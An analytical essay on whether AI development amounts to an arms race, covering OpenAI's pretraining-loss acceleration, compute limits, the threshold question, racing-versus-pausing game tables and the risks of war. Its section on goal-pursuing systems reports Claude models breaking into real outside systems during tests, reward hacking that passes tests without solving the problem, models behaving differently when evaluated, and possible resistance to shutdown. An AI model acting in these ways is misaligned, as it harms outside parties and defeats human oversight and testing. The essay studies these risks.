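This is a good reply to anyone who expects unlimited progress overnight, but faster growth, even if finite, can still leave a developer who is a few months behind at a much greater disadvantage. A four-month lead amounts to an advantage of about 12% when a doubling takes two years, but a factor of 2.5 when it takes three months.

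### Faster progress at OpenAI

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how OpenAI's pretraining loss has changed since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

To explain the measure, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over N tokens

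loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's results from testing 13 models on code from its private collection. They wrote their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss, which measures prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

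The seven-fold figure needs some caution because the steep part of the line covers less than a year and OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A return to normal progress after that pause would look like a sharp acceleration.

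That may be much of what happened. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described one of its models, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may simply have fixed its problems and then used computing power it couldn't use well before. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but the explanation fits the timing and doesn't depend on AI having helped.

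Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broader measure of ability. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The pace of progress roughly doubled around that time, but the index has not shown anything close to a sevenfold jump in 2026.

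nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts, argued in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up about twofold, once. OpenAI did so in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it, and Anthropic in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both, if Anthropic had simply adopted it later. If AI agents were the main cause, one would have to explain why OpenAI's similar speed-up came before they were any good.

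Others think AI has already helped a great deal. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from METR's November report on Anthropic's research that AI labor had roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of computing power holding it back. Earlier in the year, Anthropic said its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates that this plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive. But in the study of developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, releases grew far less than code did, so the amount of code is a poor guide to how much research gets done.

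AI is probably speeding up AI research, but the loss data can't show by how much. A better test would be whether progress keeps accelerating when the supply of chips does not. As METR (2026) notes, developers report successes more often than failures, and measuring AI's contribution requires separating it from the effects of human research and additional computing power. Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of pretraining breakthroughs, perhaps as early as 2027. Such a burst would be stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research than anything in the 2026 graph.

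### Chips, power and copied ideas

Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement is a possible route to a lasting lead, but doubt that the returns would be large enough. Developers have usually had to multiply computing power to get each further step in ability. If the easy software improvements run out, further progress will need more chips and electricity, and that capacity takes years to build. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would have a successor costing $150 billion four years later.

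A shortage of chips could also slow the search for better software. Some methods save little computing power in a small model but a lot in a large one, so researchers can't discover their value with small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson agrees that this counts against a software intelligence explosion, but only slightly. Such methods can make software progress look like stronger evidence for an explosion than it is, but he thinks this effect is small because companies probably measure that progress every few months. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could become a serious obstacle later, and that an explosion is "far from inevitable".

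Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up once the rivals' own AI starts to improve itself, and they see China's electricity supply as one of its advantages. They overstate that advantage. In 2024 China added about a third as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has, which is an enormous amount for one year, but they write that it added more than the entire grid. The larger problem is that rivals may not catch up just by starting the same process. A developer that starts four months later can fall further behind in ability until the leader reaches some limit.

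A hardware limit could also preserve a lead. Arbel and Tokson give the machines that make the most advanced chips as an example of a technology in which one side has kept its advantage for decades. If the supply of those chips becomes the main limit on AI, whoever can buy them will have an advantage that even a clever rival can't easily copy.

The argument that rivals can copy AI advances is stronger while companies keep releasing their best models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later, partly because o1 had shown that the approach worked. But a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep its best AI for its own research. Rivals could not copy the answers of a model they couldn't use, so they would depend more on spies and on employees who changed jobs.

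This feedback, which had no equivalent in electricity, could make AI spread less evenly than electricity did. That would not have to mean an arms race, since a company could pull far ahead of its commercial rivals without any government increasing its military spending.

### Whether AI has a threshold

In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described two ways a race for AI could go. AI may be an ordinary technology, in which case a country that falls two years behind has slightly worse AI and can catch up by copying or stealing what it lacks, as countries did with cars. Or AI may suddenly improve itself far beyond human ability, and whoever reaches that point first will have won before anyone else can react.

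In the second case, Alexander thinks safety matters more than who wins. If AI rewrote itself many times in one night, its makers would have no chance to find and fix mistakes between versions. They would probably lose control of it, and it would hardly matter which country they came from. He was objecting to people who dismissed the dangers because they saw AI as just another technology, but also refused to slow down because they thought losing the race would be a disaster.

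He contrasts nuclear weapons with stealth bombers. A country without stealth technology can still have bombers, though they are somewhat easier to detect, but "there is no slightly-worse-nuke that can only destroy half a city". Today's AI is like the bomber in this respect, since the many models that trail the best ones by a few months can do most of the same work. A model that falls just short of one goal, such as breaking into a particular network, may be useless for that goal, but this is true of many ordinary tools and doesn't mean that AI as a whole is useless below some threshold.

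A short lead could resolve the dilemma if it came at the right moment. Suppose a country's AI is six months ahead of its rival's at finding flaws in software, about the same lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones. In peacetime, the rival would probably have time to catch up and repair many of the flaws. At the start of a war, the leading country might use them to cut off the rival's power, communications and supplies for long enough to affect the outcome. The attack would not require superintelligence, and the leading country's own programmers could have tested it first.

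Alexander allows for this when he grants that AI might tip "a badly timed war". But the advantage has limits. Defenders can fix a flaw once they have seen an attack that uses it, so the attacker may get only one good chance. Against a nuclear power, the attacker would also have to be sure that no missiles could be launched in reply. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disable through a cyberattack. A lead of months could decide a war against a weaker country, or a short non-nuclear war between larger ones, but it is unlikely to let one great power disarm another.

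AI could also improve at a pace between ordinary progress and explosive growth in a single night. If each round of improvement takes weeks or months, as Ord's analysis makes more likely, AI could transform itself over a year or two. A leader could pull away in that time, but people would still be able to stop and test some of the steps. Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead would help with safety makes the most sense in this case.

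The dilemma therefore leaves out some important cases, but it is still a good objection to vague talk of winning. Someone worried about cyberattacks has a reason to repair networks quickly and keep attack tools away from rivals, but much less reason to hurry every kind of AI or skip tests. Someone who expects a slow takeoff needs to explain how the leader would use its extra months, because a lead used only to go faster doesn't improve safety.

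### Systems that pursue goals

A dynamo turns when something drives it and cannot plan how to reach a result. An AI agent can choose a series of steps, detect when one fails, and try something else. It can do this without being conscious, much as a chess program can set a trap. This ability is useful, but the agent may also choose steps that nobody wanted.

Researchers call this the alignment problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways it can arise. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For instance, if they want a program that works properly but reward passing its tests, the AI may find a way to pass without solving the problem. Or the AI may behave well in training for reasons its developers don't know, because very different goals can lead to the same behavior there. The difference may appear only when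 people use the AI for something new.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic's September 2026 report "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that everything was a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Claude discounted signs that the systems were real and kept pursuing its task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions, but judged the behavior misaligned.

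People caused part of the problem, and ordinary precautions could have prevented it. A test machine with no internet connection cannot reach anyone else's computer. Early electrical systems started fires and killed people, and engineers responded with fuses, better insulation and building codes. AI companies may be able to do the same with restricted permissions, isolated test networks and constant monitoring. The incidents are good evidence that AI needs such precautions, but they don't show that it will escape human control.

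Unlike electrical wiring, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. METR researchers looked at 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because something about the setup looks fake. A good test result is then weaker evidence of what the model will do elsewhere. A much more capable AI might also resist being switched off, since it could not finish its task if people stopped it. Rendall and colleagues argue that even without hating people, it could harm them as a side effect, as a builder might destroy an anthill.

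Competition makes these problems harder to manage, because people in a hurry supervise less. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

The clearest difference between AI and electricity is that AI systems act. AI differs just as much from dreadnoughts and warheads, which did not choose their own methods either. The British navy in 1909 could worry about German ships without worrying about what its own ships would do.

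### When racing is a mistake

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, accepts that many people are hurrying to build AI, but denies that this settles whether hurrying is in their interest. She compares them to champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify accepting high risks to others and giving up on agreements, which they do because they assume that no rival would ever slow down. Both justifications require that racing is each side's best choice. Grace compares the alternative to a set of cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

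A simple game shows when a country gains by racing. Suppose two equally capable countries can each race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Getting it first is worth 100 to a country and getting it second is worth nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of being first and there is no danger. If only one races, it gets there first, but there is a 15% chance that it causes a catastrophe that harms both. If both race, each program carries that risk, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%.

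If a catastrophe costs each country 100, the expected results for either country are these:

| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | −15 |
| Race | 70 | 8 |

The 70, for example, is an 85% chance of gaining 100 minus a 15% chance of losing 100. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 8 each. They would have got 50 each if both had paused. Here the incentives do create a race, and the two countries could escape it only through an agreement they both trusted.

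Now suppose that a catastrophe costs each country 500, because it could destroy the country itself and not only its position in the world.

| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | −75 |
| Race | 10 | −103 |

Pausing is now better in both columns, so even a country that cares only about itself should pause, whether or not its rival races. At a cost of around 250, each country does best by matching the other's choice, so its decision depends on whether it trusts the other to pause.

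The 15% comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which uses a more detailed game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. The paper bases the figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction is often around 5%, though many see a larger risk of other disasters. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. If the risk for each program were 5%, racing would again be the better choice in both columns, even with a cost of 500, so the argument depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can check.

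Whether a country should race also depends on what it gets if it comes second. If AI spreads as electricity did, that country might still enjoy many of the benefits. Suppose that coming second is worth 60 instead of nothing, while the risk stays at 15% and the harm at 100. Pausing is then better than racing whether the other country pauses (80 against 70) or races (36 against 30). People who think AI will spread widely often disagree with people who think it could be very dangerous, but both groups have given a reason not to race.

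The games assume that neither country is ahead. In the version by Roussel and colleagues, a country with a large lead can sensibly pause, while the country behind takes risks to overtake it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the United States to slow down alone. Governments also act on the risk they perceive, so a country that thinks the danger is exaggerated will race even if the second table is correct.

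Grace's argument supports a narrower conclusion than her wording suggests. She calls something an arms race only if the incentives reward speed. By Wallace's definition, rival states can be in an arms race that benefits neither, and Germany's naval program before 1914 may be an example. If the second table is right, an arms race in AI would be foolish but could still happen.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which seem to be racing hardest, have recently discussed limits. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would help competitors see where it stood, but proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's figures and wrote that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Companies could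 easily get around a limit on pretraining loss alone by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. The figures are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Even so, rivals in an arms race don't usually publish such measurements to help each other slow down.

### What a race would risk

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would bring three dangers: a country might lose the race, the race might start a war, and everyone might lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from older arms races, but the third is new.

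The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Because AI is hard to measure, two rival countries could each believe they were the stronger one. One of them might not know that an intruder was already in its networks. If a government saw that a rival's AI was improving extremely fast, it might attack before the rival became unbeatable, or give machines more control over nuclear weapons so it could respond faster. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.

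They don't think such an attack is likely at present. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China would lightly bomb the other's data centers when both have nuclear weapons. But dismissing superintelligence also makes governments less likely to prepare for losing control of it. If evidence of an intelligence explosion suddenly changed their minds, they might have to deal with the threat of an attack and a loss of control at the same time.

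A race would make it harder to keep control of AI because safe AI takes longer to build than unsafe AI. Developers would have less time for safety research and more reason to keep their results secret. The least cautious developer could also determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues therefore doubt Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to gain a lead and then use part of that lead to work on safety. China might not accept falling behind, and an American government that had won the race might not want to slow down.

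Their warning matters most if superintelligence is possible fairly soon, which remains uncertain. It applies even if the probability is low, because the loss could be permanent. But it supports caution more clearly than it supports any particular agreement. An international ban would need inspections that governments might refuse, as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan. Better algorithms could also eventually let people build dangerous AI with ordinary hardware.

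Cooperation on safety research may be easier. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization, because it did not want a rogue officer to launch a Soviet missile. Similarly, no country would want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But some methods for making AI follow instructions also make it more useful, so a government might hesitate to share them.
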